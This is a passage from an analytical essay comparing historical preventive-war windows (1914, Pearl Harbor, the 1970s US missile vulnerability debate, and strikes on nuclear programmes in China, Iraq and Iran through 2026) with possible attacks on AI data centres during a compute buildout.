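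### How an AI buildout differs

Russia and the United States passed their arms programmes through legislatures, so foreign military staffs could read the budgets and dates and calculate when their own position would become hopeless. A publicly funded programme to harden data centres might be just as easy to follow, particularly in a democracy. But it would be harder to tell when the window would end, because it closes gradually and a training run usually has no published finishing date.

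Uncertainty about the date weakens the argument that an attacker must act by a particular month, but it may not make the attacker feel safe. Janushkevich's account shows how a general belief that war was coming could make each day of delay seem dangerous, even though the programme was three years from completion.

Germany and Japan also had few ways left to keep up with their rivals. Germany could not easily pay for more soldiers, and Japan could not build enough ships. A state that is behind in AI but can still get chips and electricity is not yet in that position.

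Japan's decision nonetheless shows that a poor chance of victory does not always deter an attack. Its leaders compared the war with the future they expected if they did nothing, which they thought was intolerable. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently powerless might reason the same way.

A state that attacked American or Chinese data centres could lose its cities within a day, a danger that neither Germany nor Japan faced because nobody had nuclear weapons in 1914 or 1941. Sugiyama expected to capture enemy bases, make Japan's position invulnerable and then use diplomacy to end the war, and even defeat seemed likely to come slowly. Van Evera argues that nuclear weapons make war between ordinary states less likely, including wars that arise from windows, though he thinks they make reckless states more dangerous. The two cases may therefore be a better guide to attacks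 on data centres in countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally.

Germany and Japan, however, had to start a full-scale war, whereas a rival could begin with a raid on a few buildings or with sabotage it could deny. Being able to start small could make a rival more willing to consider an attack, even if nobody could be sure the fighting would stay limited.

A raid might also fail to stop the build-up. At Pearl Harbor, Japan attacked the existing American fleet while the new ships were under construction in American yards. Van Evera calls the attack a tactical success and a strategic disaster because it united the American public behind the war. A strike on data centres would hit the programme that the attacker feared, but the victim might rebuild with far more money and public support than before.

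## The American missile window of the 1970s and 1980s

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war because they thought they were losing their best chance to win. In the 1970s, American hawks feared that the Soviet Union was about to get such a chance, because its missiles would threaten American silos years before replacements that could survive an attack were ready. This case is closer to the problem with AI compute than the earlier two, because the country that felt exposed spent those years trying to protect itself.

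### What the hawks feared

The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in underground silos, 1,000 of them Minutemen. As long as each Soviet missile carried one warhead, the Soviet Union had to use at least one missile for every silo it attacked. In 1974 it began deploying missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each at a different target. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the American ones. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could send two warheads to almost every silo.

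Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, made the best-known version of the argument. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) sets out Nitze's reasoning. After a Soviet attack on its land-based missiles, the United States would still have its submarines and bombers, but the Soviet Union would have most of its missiles left and could use them against American cities, so a president would not dare to retaliate. Soviet leaders could work this out in advance and extract concessions in a crisis without firing anything. Nitze's fear was therefore partly about the bargains a weaker United States would have to accept, much like the fear Fearon describes in the case of Kuwait.

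Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and other critics replied that the attack would probably fail, and that even if it succeeded, no Soviet leader could count on a president to do nothing after about two thousand nuclear explosions on American soil. They thought the United States needed only enough surviving weapons to devastate the attacker.

Nitze was a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of hawks formed in 1976. Ronald Reagan made the missile gap a theme of his 1980 presidential campaign, and members of the committee later took senior posts in his administration. The committee's members expected the dangerous years to begin in the early 1980s, when the accurate Soviet missiles were due, and to last until the United States had its own new missiles in the mid or late 1980s.

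The predicted date of vulnerability had already been pushed back once. Leitenberg traces the warnings back to 1969, and in the early 1970s the Defense Department thought the silos might be vulnerable by mid-decade.

### Why the miss distance mattered so much

Analysts describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, which is the distance from the target within which half of its warheads land. The lethal radius, LR, is the distance within which an explosion would destroy the silo. It depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

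1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo, because half the warheads land close enough. If the lethal radius is 1.5 times the CEP, the chance is 79%. Two warheads would then both fail about 4.4% of the time (21% of 21%), so together they have about a 96% chance of destroying the silo. If 1,000 silos were each attacked with two warheads, about 44 would survive.

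If the missiles miss by twice as much, the ratio falls to 0.75. Each warhead then has a 32% chance of destroying its silo, and two together have a 54% chance, so about 460 of the 1,000 silos would survive. This change in the accuracy estimate alone turns an attack that nearly disarms the land-based force into one that leaves almost half of it.

The formula is so sensitive because it squares the ratio. Halving the miss distance helps the attacker as much as making each warhead eight times as powerful. American analysts could count Soviet missiles fairly well from satellites, but they had to infer accuracy from limited evidence about test flights.

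The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances. If 15% of warheads fail, the chance of destroying a silo with two falls from 96% to 89%. The formula assumes that the two warheads miss independently, so it overestimates the chance of success if a shared guidance error sends both to the same wrong place. The first explosions might also destroy warheads arriving just behind them. Neither country had ever tested a missile on its wartime route, let alone fired hundreds at once. Leitenberg thinks that most published estimates greatly exaggerated the likely American losses because they ignored such problems.

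### What the Soviet records show

In 1974 American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres and expected the next generation to reach 280 metres in the early 1980s. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, review its evidence. Later estimates lowered the CEP of the existing missiles to about 400 metres, which made little difference by itself.

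American analysts made a larger mistake after the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles in October 1977. They apparently took these for the next generation, arriving years early, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres.

Podvig compared these estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

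| Soviet missiles | Entered service | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles | 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Next generation | 1988 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220 m |

Even the cautious estimate of 1974 overstated Soviet accuracy. The improved missiles missed by about 1.6 times as much as American analysts thought. In the example above, an error of that size would cut the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads from 96% to about 70%, so about 300 silos would survive instead of 44. The Soviet Union eventually built missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it decided to develop them only in 1983.

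Podvig then estimated what the whole Soviet force could have done, using the missiles' real accuracy and the number in service. His simple model matches the American intelligence estimates when he uses their assumptions, so his results differ from theirs because of the data, not his method. He concludes that the window never existed, because the Soviet Union could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force.

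That may be slightly too strong, because he also finds that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. A 1981 estimate put the expected damage at 75% to 80%. It might be fairer to say that the capability arrived about ten years late, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

The records also suggest that Soviet planners cared more about protecting their own missiles than about destroying American ones. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. They presumably knew how inaccurate their missiles were, so their restraint in these years is weak evidence of whether a real window would have tempted them.

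The American mistake still helped to justify a large military build-up. A government that overestimated a rival's ability to disable its data centres might likewise start a crash programme to harden them, which would give the rival a deadline for any attack.

### Hiding missiles among thousands of shelters

The planned replacement was the MX, a missile with ten warheads. In an ordinary silo it would have been a tempting target, because two Soviet warheads might destroy ten American ones. According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the search for a safer way to base missiles had begun in the mid-1960s. In September 1979 President Carter announced a plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, which the Air Force wanted to build in the deserts of Nevada and Utah.

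*Echoes That Never Were* (Pomeroy, 2006) describes how the system would have worked. Each missile would have had its own loop of road with 23 shelters. A transporter would have moved the missile between shelters, and the Air Force could also have moved decoys that imitated its weight, heat and vibration. Boeing built a prototype transporter that was about 50 metres long and weighed about 500 tonnes empty. An attacker that could not find the missile would have had to use at least 23 warheads to be sure of destroying the ten it carried. Crews would have periodically opened ports in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could check that each loop held only one missile.

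A data centre would be harder to hide this way, because a convincing decoy would have to appear to use hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

The Air Force estimated that the MX missile programme would cost $33 billion in 1980 dollars, and critics thought the cost might reach $55 billion. General John Hepfer, who ran the programme, admitted that the official figure "was produced from air". Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that nobody could yet predict the final cost or the number of shelters.

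Much of the uncertainty was about what the Soviet Union would do. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, Soule and Davison (1979) estimated the cost of a similar system for the Congressional Budget Office. They assumed that the United States wanted 1,000 warheads to survive an attack, and calculated how much it would have to spend on missiles and shelters for different numbers of Soviet warheads.

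| Soviet response | Soviet warheads | Cost to the United States (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts lower limits than those in SALT II | 3,900 | 27 |
| Does not respond | 5,928 | 35 |
| Adds as many warheads as SALT II allows | 8,200 | 41 |
| Exceeds SALT II by adding missiles | 9,100 | 45 |
| Exceeds SALT II by putting more warheads on each missile | 15,000 | 48 |
| Does both | 23,000 | 63 |

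If the Soviet Union had nearly four times as many warheads, the cost to the United States would rise by only 80%. William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, argued that the United States could build 2,000 shelters a year in an emergency, and hoped Soviet leaders would see that racing was foolish. The Soviet Union had been adding only about 500 land-based warheads a year in the mid-1970s.

But the Soviet Union could have moved much faster by putting more warheads on each missile. Podvig reports that the Soviets considered a version of their heaviest missile with as many as 38 warheads before SALT II set limits. The shelters therefore depended on SALT II's limits, although the US Senate never approved the treaty.

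*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a comparison of the main ways to base the missile by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that 4,600 shelters would be too few if the Soviet build-up continued, and that the United States would need about 8,250 by 1990. Construction would take so long that officials would have to choose the number before they knew what the Soviet Union was building. It later emerged that the Soviet Union had planned to level off at 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads, although a huge American shelter programme might have changed that plan.

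Even if built on schedule, the shelters would have come too late for most of the years the hawks feared. The Office of Technology Assessment did not expect any basing method to protect many MX missiles much before the end of the 1980s. The first missiles might be ready in 1986 or 1987, but they would be no safer than Minuteman until enough shelters existed.

Shelters protect very little while the attacker has enough warheads to hit all of them. Soule and Davison calculated that the first 500 surviving warheads would cost $31 billion, but that another $10 billion would buy 1,500 more. The window would have stayed open through most of the construction and then closed quickly. By Powell's reasoning about sudden shifts in power, closing it that quickly would have been dangerous. By contrast, each MX missile on a small submarine would have been safe as soon as it went to sea, but OTA thought these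 submarines were unlikely to be ready before 1990.

The same difference could matter for AI compute. A bunker with working chips, much like a submarine, is useful as soon as it enters service, but a plan that relies on having more sites than a rival can attack may offer little protection until it is nearly complete.

Local opposition made the shelters even harder to build. The system would have spread over 12,000 to 15,000 square miles, about the area of Maryland or somewhat more. The Air Force estimated that construction alone might require 15,000 to 25,000 workers and up to 570,000 acre-feet of water in a desert region. OTA warned that thousands of square miles of rangeland could become unproductive. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, a Democrat like Carter, said that the system would be "as permanent as the pyramids" and promised to oppose the Air Force over its environmental data.

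Reagan had campaigned on the window of vulnerability, but in October 1981 he cancelled the shelters, which were the main plan for closing it. In a letter that month to the advice columnist Ann Landers, he called the plan a "ridiculous idea". He had no agreed alternative, and proposed to put the first MX missiles in strengthened silos while the Pentagon kept looking for something better.

### Launching before the warheads arrive

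If the missiles could not survive an attack, the United States could fire them before the Soviet warheads landed. Officials called this "launch on warning" or "launch under attack." It was cheap because it needed few new weapons. Soviet land-based missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, and American satellites could detect them soon after launch.

Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that officials argued from the late 1950s about launching missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, thought in 1970 that the mere possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos unattractive, because the attacker might find them empty. He later became Carter's defence secretary and supported adding the option to the nuclear war plan. A Pentagon review called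 it an "interim measure" that could not replace making the missiles less vulnerable. The option entered the plan on 1 October 1979.

Nitze, who had done much to publicise the weakness, disliked this remedy. In 1970 he had called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he accepted that the United States might be forced to adopt it. A week after the option entered the plan, William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected in writing that the warning systems were not good enough and that many of the missiles would be aimed at empty Soviet silos.

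A month later, on 9 November 1979, the command responsible for North American air defence received a false warning of a Soviet attack. The episode offers some support to both sides, because the warning system produced the error but its satellites and other sensors also helped officials recognise it in time.

A 1981 Pentagon study cast doubt on whether the United States could launch its missiles in time after warning of an attack. In one scenario, Soviet submarines would attack the American command network first, leaving about three and a half minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the orders. The study rated the chance of assured success as "extremely low". Reagan's policy was to keep Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, without depending on it.

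Von Hippel notes that the interim measure is still in place, long after the danger that justified it has passed. In an emergency, an AI developer that receives a warning can respond much more safely by copying its latest checkpoint to another site, and a false alarm would then do very little harm.

### How the United States came to accept the gap

In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. It accepted that the silos might be vulnerable but thought a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. According to Leitenberg, the commission reasoned that it was acceptable for one part of the force to be vulnerable as long as other parts were not. The submarines at sea would survive, and many bombers could take off before an attack reached them.

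Timing also made it hard for an attacker to destroy both the bombers and the missile silos. Missiles fired from submarines could reach American airfields in about 15 minutes, but land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the explosions at the airfields would give the president unmistakable evidence of an attack while the silos were still intact. If it delayed the submarine missiles to arrive with the land-based ones, the bombers would have more time to escape.

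Little of this argument was new in 1983. The United States had operated a large missile submarine force since the 1960s, and Nitze's critics had argued much the same thing when he first described the danger. A 1980 intelligence estimate found that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. The government seems to have accepted the argument largely because it had run out of politically acceptable ways to protect the missiles.

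The United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, where they were as exposed as the Minuteman missiles around them. They were also more attractive targets, because each carried ten warheads. After 2010 the United States made the remaining Minuteman missiles less attractive by cutting each from three warheads to one, so an attacker would now have to use more warheads than it could expect to destroy.

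By this reasoning, AI compute may be harder to defend because it has no equally good substitute. Submarines could do the silo missiles' most important job, retaliating against an attacker, but they cannot train a model if the data centres are gone. They could still deter an attack on the data centres if the rival thought the United States might launch their missiles in response. That threat is less believable after an attack that destroys a few buildings than after one that sets off two thousand nuclear explosions.

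### The Soviet and Chinese silos

The Soviet Union had better reason to worry about its silos than the United States did. Podvig finds that in 1979 about 40% of Soviet silos could withstand at most a tenth of the blast pressure that the strongest could. American analysts thought Soviet silos were several times as strong as they were. Podvig estimates that an American first strike that year would have left about 300 Soviet land-based missiles able to retaliate, and that the number was falling as American warheads became more accurate and powerful.

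The MX entered service in 1986, and the accurate Trident II submarine missile followed in 1990. Von Hippel treats the Soviet and Chinese move to mobile launchers as a response to these weapons. Podvig's dates suggest that the Soviet Union began its move well before the weapons entered service. It began work on a mobile intercontinental missile in 1969 and on the truck-mounted Topol in 1977, having seen that there was a limit to how much it could strengthen its silos. It deployed the first Topols in 1985, a year before the MX entered service. By 1990, 321 of its 1,398 intercontinental missiles were on trucks or trains.

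This was a real buildout window, and it closed gradually over several years without an American attack. China also moved a significant part of its force onto mobile launchers in peacetime. These cases count against the idea that a rival will usually strike before its target becomes harder to hit. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because American leaders thought Soviet silos were much stronger than they were and so may not have known how good their chance was.

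They also expected terrible losses from whatever survived, as in the strike-or-wait example where the losses from a strike are too great at any date. The American advantage had been far greater in the early 1960s. Henry Kissinger later estimated that during the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons and the United States had about 2,000. Yet when President Kennedy's advisers told him that a war begun by an American first strike could still kill 30 million Americans, he concluded such a strike was "not possible for us".

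## Nuclear programmes that were struck before completion, and some that were not

Fear of nuclear retaliation held Kennedy back from a first strike on the Soviet Union. A country that is still building its first bomb cannot retaliate on that scale, so a rival may find an attack more tempting. Its nuclear programme is also more like an AI project than a missile silo is, because it depends on a few large industrial sites that a rival fears mainly for what they will eventually produce. Governments have several times had to decide whether to bomb such sites before the owner could finish or bury them, and they attacked in some cases but not in others.

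### The Soviet Union up to 1954

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and it kept a large lead for years after the first Soviet test. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who saw a case for attacking the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in American planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the ideal of never striking first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that officials worried about their shrinking lead until 1954, when Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected preventive war. Attacking the Soviet nuclear programme would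 probably have meant fighting a world war, in which the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe.

### China in 1963 and 1964

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president thought a Chinese nuclear test was "likely to be historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show how far his administration went in looking for ways to prevent it. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop.

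That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long report on how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The more forceful options included:

- sabotage, infiltration or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who governed Taiwan
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border
- conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites
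- a tactical nuclear attack on a single Chinese target

General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, advised against overt force. He wrote that even if the United States coerced China into signing a treaty, nobody could guarantee that China would keep to it. He also expected retaliation unless the Soviet Union took part or at least approved, in which case China might give way quickly.

Kennedy had wondered since 1961 about working with Moscow against China's nuclear programme, and the growing quarrel between China and the Soviet Union made this seem more plausible. A Pentagon official drafted a plan that began with political persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a proposed NATO nuclear force, which Moscow disliked because West Germany would have taken part. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find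 out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained" because countries without them shouted the loudest.

The Kennedy administration then considered acting against China's nuclear sites without Soviet help. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou, one of the suspected sites, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, but his officials agreed to set up a joint planning group. In December, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack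 on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. He reasoned that Chinese leaders would probably remain cautious, because the United States would be able to hit China with nuclear weapons while China would not be able to hit the United States. A White House aide noticed that if Johnson was right, there was much less reason to attack.

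In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He thought an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. The United States might not have found all the important sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. A covert raid by Nationalist commandos was the most politically feasible option, but Johnson preferred to save even that for a case of open Chinese aggression. He did see some benefits in an attack, including that it would remove India's most immediate reason for building its own bomb (India tested a nuclear device in 1974).

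Kennedy was dead by then, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, was less alarmed. On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. On 25 September Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador again, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Burr and Richelson think this effectively settled the matter.

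The United States also misjudged its deadline. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. They believed the Lanzhou plant was behind schedule, but it had produced its first suitable uranium in January 1964. That August, satellite photographs showed a test site that could be ready within two months. The CIA still expected no test before the end of the year because it thought China lacked the material. On 15 October, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months, and China tested the next day.

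American analysts had photographs of the Chinese nuclear sites at Baotou and Lanzhou but misunderstood what was happening inside them. If the United States had waited for what it believed was the last safe moment to attack, it would have waited too long. A raid on Baotou alone would also have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou standing. A government watching a rival's data centre would have much the same difficulty working out what was happening inside.

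Bundy later dismissed the episode as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The records show that there was serious planning, but historians still disagree about whether Kennedy was ever close to ordering an attack.

### Iraq in 1981

Israel faced a similar decision over Osirak, a large research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and was helping to build near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The political scientist Levy, who includes Osirak among his cases, argues that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses an important military threshold, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest example.

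The Israeli government expected Iraq to start the reactor in July or September 1981, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June. Bombing it after it had started could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that no Israeli government would have been willing to bomb it then. A window can therefore close because an attack becomes much harder to justify, even if the target is just as easy to hit.

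Israel's election on 30 June gave Begin another deadline, because he might lose and he doubted that his opponent would order the attack. Lyndon Johnson's election had instead been a reason to leave China alone.

Iraq was in a poor position to retaliate because it was already at war with Iran, whose aircraft had damaged the site the previous September. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and the United States delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months. The consequences for Israel were otherwise small.

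Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that the raid on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, which was slower and more difficult than using the reactor, but within ten years it was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed his reliability, but the expansion is well documented.

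The political scientist Richard Betts calls it a fallacy to treat Osirak as proof that bombing works. It is hard to know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The reactor was under international inspection and French technicians were working there, so Iraq would have had difficulty hiding any use of it for a bomb. But Saddam Hussein might well have started a secret programme eventually, and he would then have had a reactor too. Defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed finally stopped Iraq. The inspectors found far more than American intelligence had known about before the war.

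### Iran and the "zone of immunity"

Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed the site in September 2009, and by January 2012 Iran was enriching uranium there. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%.

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned in 2011 and 2012 that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", the point at which it would have enough of its programme under a mountain to finish a bomb without Israel being able to stop it. Iran could reach that point before even deciding to build a bomb. Barak's deadline therefore fell well before the date most governments cared about, which was when Iran might have a weapon.

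The closest historical parallel to the buildout window is Iran's transfer of its most important centrifuges to a bunker. The move was public knowledge, and Israel had announced that time was running out. In February 2012 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the American defence secretary saw a strong likelihood of an Israeli attack between April and June, but Israel did not attack in those months.

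Israel's leaders had disagreed about whether to attack. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had wanted to strike in each year from 2010 to 2012. In 2010, he said, the head of the armed forces would not confirm that they were ready. In 2011 two ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 the timing clashed with a joint exercise with the United States. Several current and former security chiefs also opposed an attack. The Lebanese militia Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, had tens of thousands of rockets that it could fire at Israeli cities.

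The zone of immunity also applied only to Israel. The United States had much heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them, so it could wait longer. President Obama opposed an Israeli strike but promised not to let Iran obtain a nuclear weapon. If Israel believed him, it could let its own window close without leaving Iran safe from attack, but it would then depend on a later American president being willing to act.

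Some of Israel's public warnings may have been meant to frighten other governments into imposing sanctions on Iran, and those governments did impose them. A government that talks about a closing window may therefore be bargaining, so its deadline is weak evidence that it intends to attack. In September 2012 Netanyahu proposed a new limit, based on how much partly enriched uranium Iran had. Iran stayed below it by converting some of the material into a form that was harder to enrich further.

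In 2015 the parties reached a deal under which Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines used for enrichment) and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. The United States left the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still finding that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. This differs from Fearon's model of the commitment problem, in which the rising state is the one that later breaks its promises.

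### What had changed by June 2025

By the summer of 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years and had stockpiled more than 400 kg at that level. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses a measure by which that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done. Even so, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

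Iran had also become much less able to hurt Israel. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed much of its arsenal. Syria's government, another ally of Iran, fell in December. Iran's two large missile and drone attacks on Israel that year had done little damage, and Israel had then crippled some of Iran's best air defences. Netanyahu later said that he ordered preparations for an attack on the nuclear programme in November 2024, shortly after the attacks on Hezbollah.

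This order fits a window of opportunity that came from Iran's temporary weakness and would close as Iran replaced its air defences and missiles. It was not the window Barak had described, because Fordow had been operating for more than thirteen years and Israel still could not destroy it. A state that plans to protect its data centres could face a similar danger if a war or political crisis weakened its defences for a few months, even if construction was going well.

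American support mattered at least as much. President Trump had given Iran about two months to agree to a new deal. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, just after that period ended, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days later. Israel began the campaign without the weapons to finish it, because its bombs could not reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which was built inside a mountain. The United States joined nine days after Israel's first strikes and used its heaviest conventional bombs, which could reach Fordow, on that plant and another at Natanz.

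Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel during the twelve days of fighting. They killed about 30 people and did considerable damage, but this was far less than many Israelis had feared in 2012. Iran's attack on an American base in Qatar came with advance warning and killed nobody.

### What the bombing did to the buried sites

The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Trump said the campaign had "obliterated" the programme, but the Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the attacks had set Iran back by one to two years.

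Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to the enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The United States had attacked Isfahan with cruise missiles, and its top general reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the bombs it had used at Fordow.

Iran's enriched uranium was a little like a training checkpoint, because it preserved years of work in a form small enough to move, although Iran could not copy it. If Iran can still reach the uranium, a modest number of surviving centrifuges might be enough to enrich it to weapons grade.

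The attack also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let them in, and the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant may be in the tunnels.

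Iran has also kept inspectors out of all the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Before the attack, inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium stockpile and visiting Fordow. In June 2026 the IAEA called itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" (Ynetnews, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Its governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026). By November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium. The United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

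The first campaign set Iran's nuclear programme back by one or two years, but Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again about eight months later, on 28 February 2026, and Trump again gave the programme as one of his reasons. Iran's retaliation was much broader than before and included attacks on data centres in the Gulf. Ynetnews' *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) notes that American forces concentrated on targets other than nuclear sites. By September, neither war had struck what may be Iran's best protected nuclear site.

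Iran began digging at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in 2020 and said it would build a centrifuge factory there. Inspectors have never visited. Analysts estimate that parts of the site lie under 80 to 100 metres of granite, possibly deeper than Fordow, according to Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Most of the digging seems to be over, and ABP Live's *Iran's Nuclear Site Sees Construction Surge Days After Trump Strike Threat* (2026) describes a shift towards work inside the mountain and stronger protection outside it. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran has moved centrifuges there, but the satellite analysts could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

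This looks like Robert Johnson's prediction about China coming true in Iran. Iran was already digging before anyone bombed it, but it has worked faster since. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst who favours a hard line on Iran, thinks the chance to destroy Pickaxe may already have narrowed. He suggests the United States could try to seal the entrances instead, which would make the site slow and expensive to use. A buried data centre might be easier to disable this way, because it would need constant electricity and cooling from outside.

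Trump has threatened several times to bomb Pickaxe and has made its fate depend on negotiations. The site was under construction for more than five years within range of two hostile air forces, which went to war with Iran twice in that time without attacking it. They may have been unable to do enough damage, or may have had more urgent targets. Either way, Iran's hardening of the site was not enough by itself to provoke an attack.

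The United States is also trying to reopen the window. In September 2025 it awarded a contract to start work on a bomb that can reach deeper targets than its current one. Four days before the 2026 war, a Pentagon official signed an emergency contract to repair an underground test site. Sources told CNN that tests there were meant to help find a way to attack Iran's deepest facilities, according to JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands* (2026). Because of this work, Iran cannot know how long Pickaxe will stay safe, and the United States may have less reason to rush an attack.

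### What the attacks from 1941 to 2000 have in common

A larger set of cases is useful because the few famous ones may be misleading. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They count a use of force as an attack only if it was meant to delay the other country's acquisition of nuclear bombs.

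Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons on more than a dozen occasions since 1941. Many of these attacks happened during wars that began for other reasons. During the Second World War, for example, the Allies raided a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research, and in the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr.

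Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or to consider doing so, under three conditions:

- The two states had fought each other violently in the past.
- The state with the programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had very different foreign policy interests.

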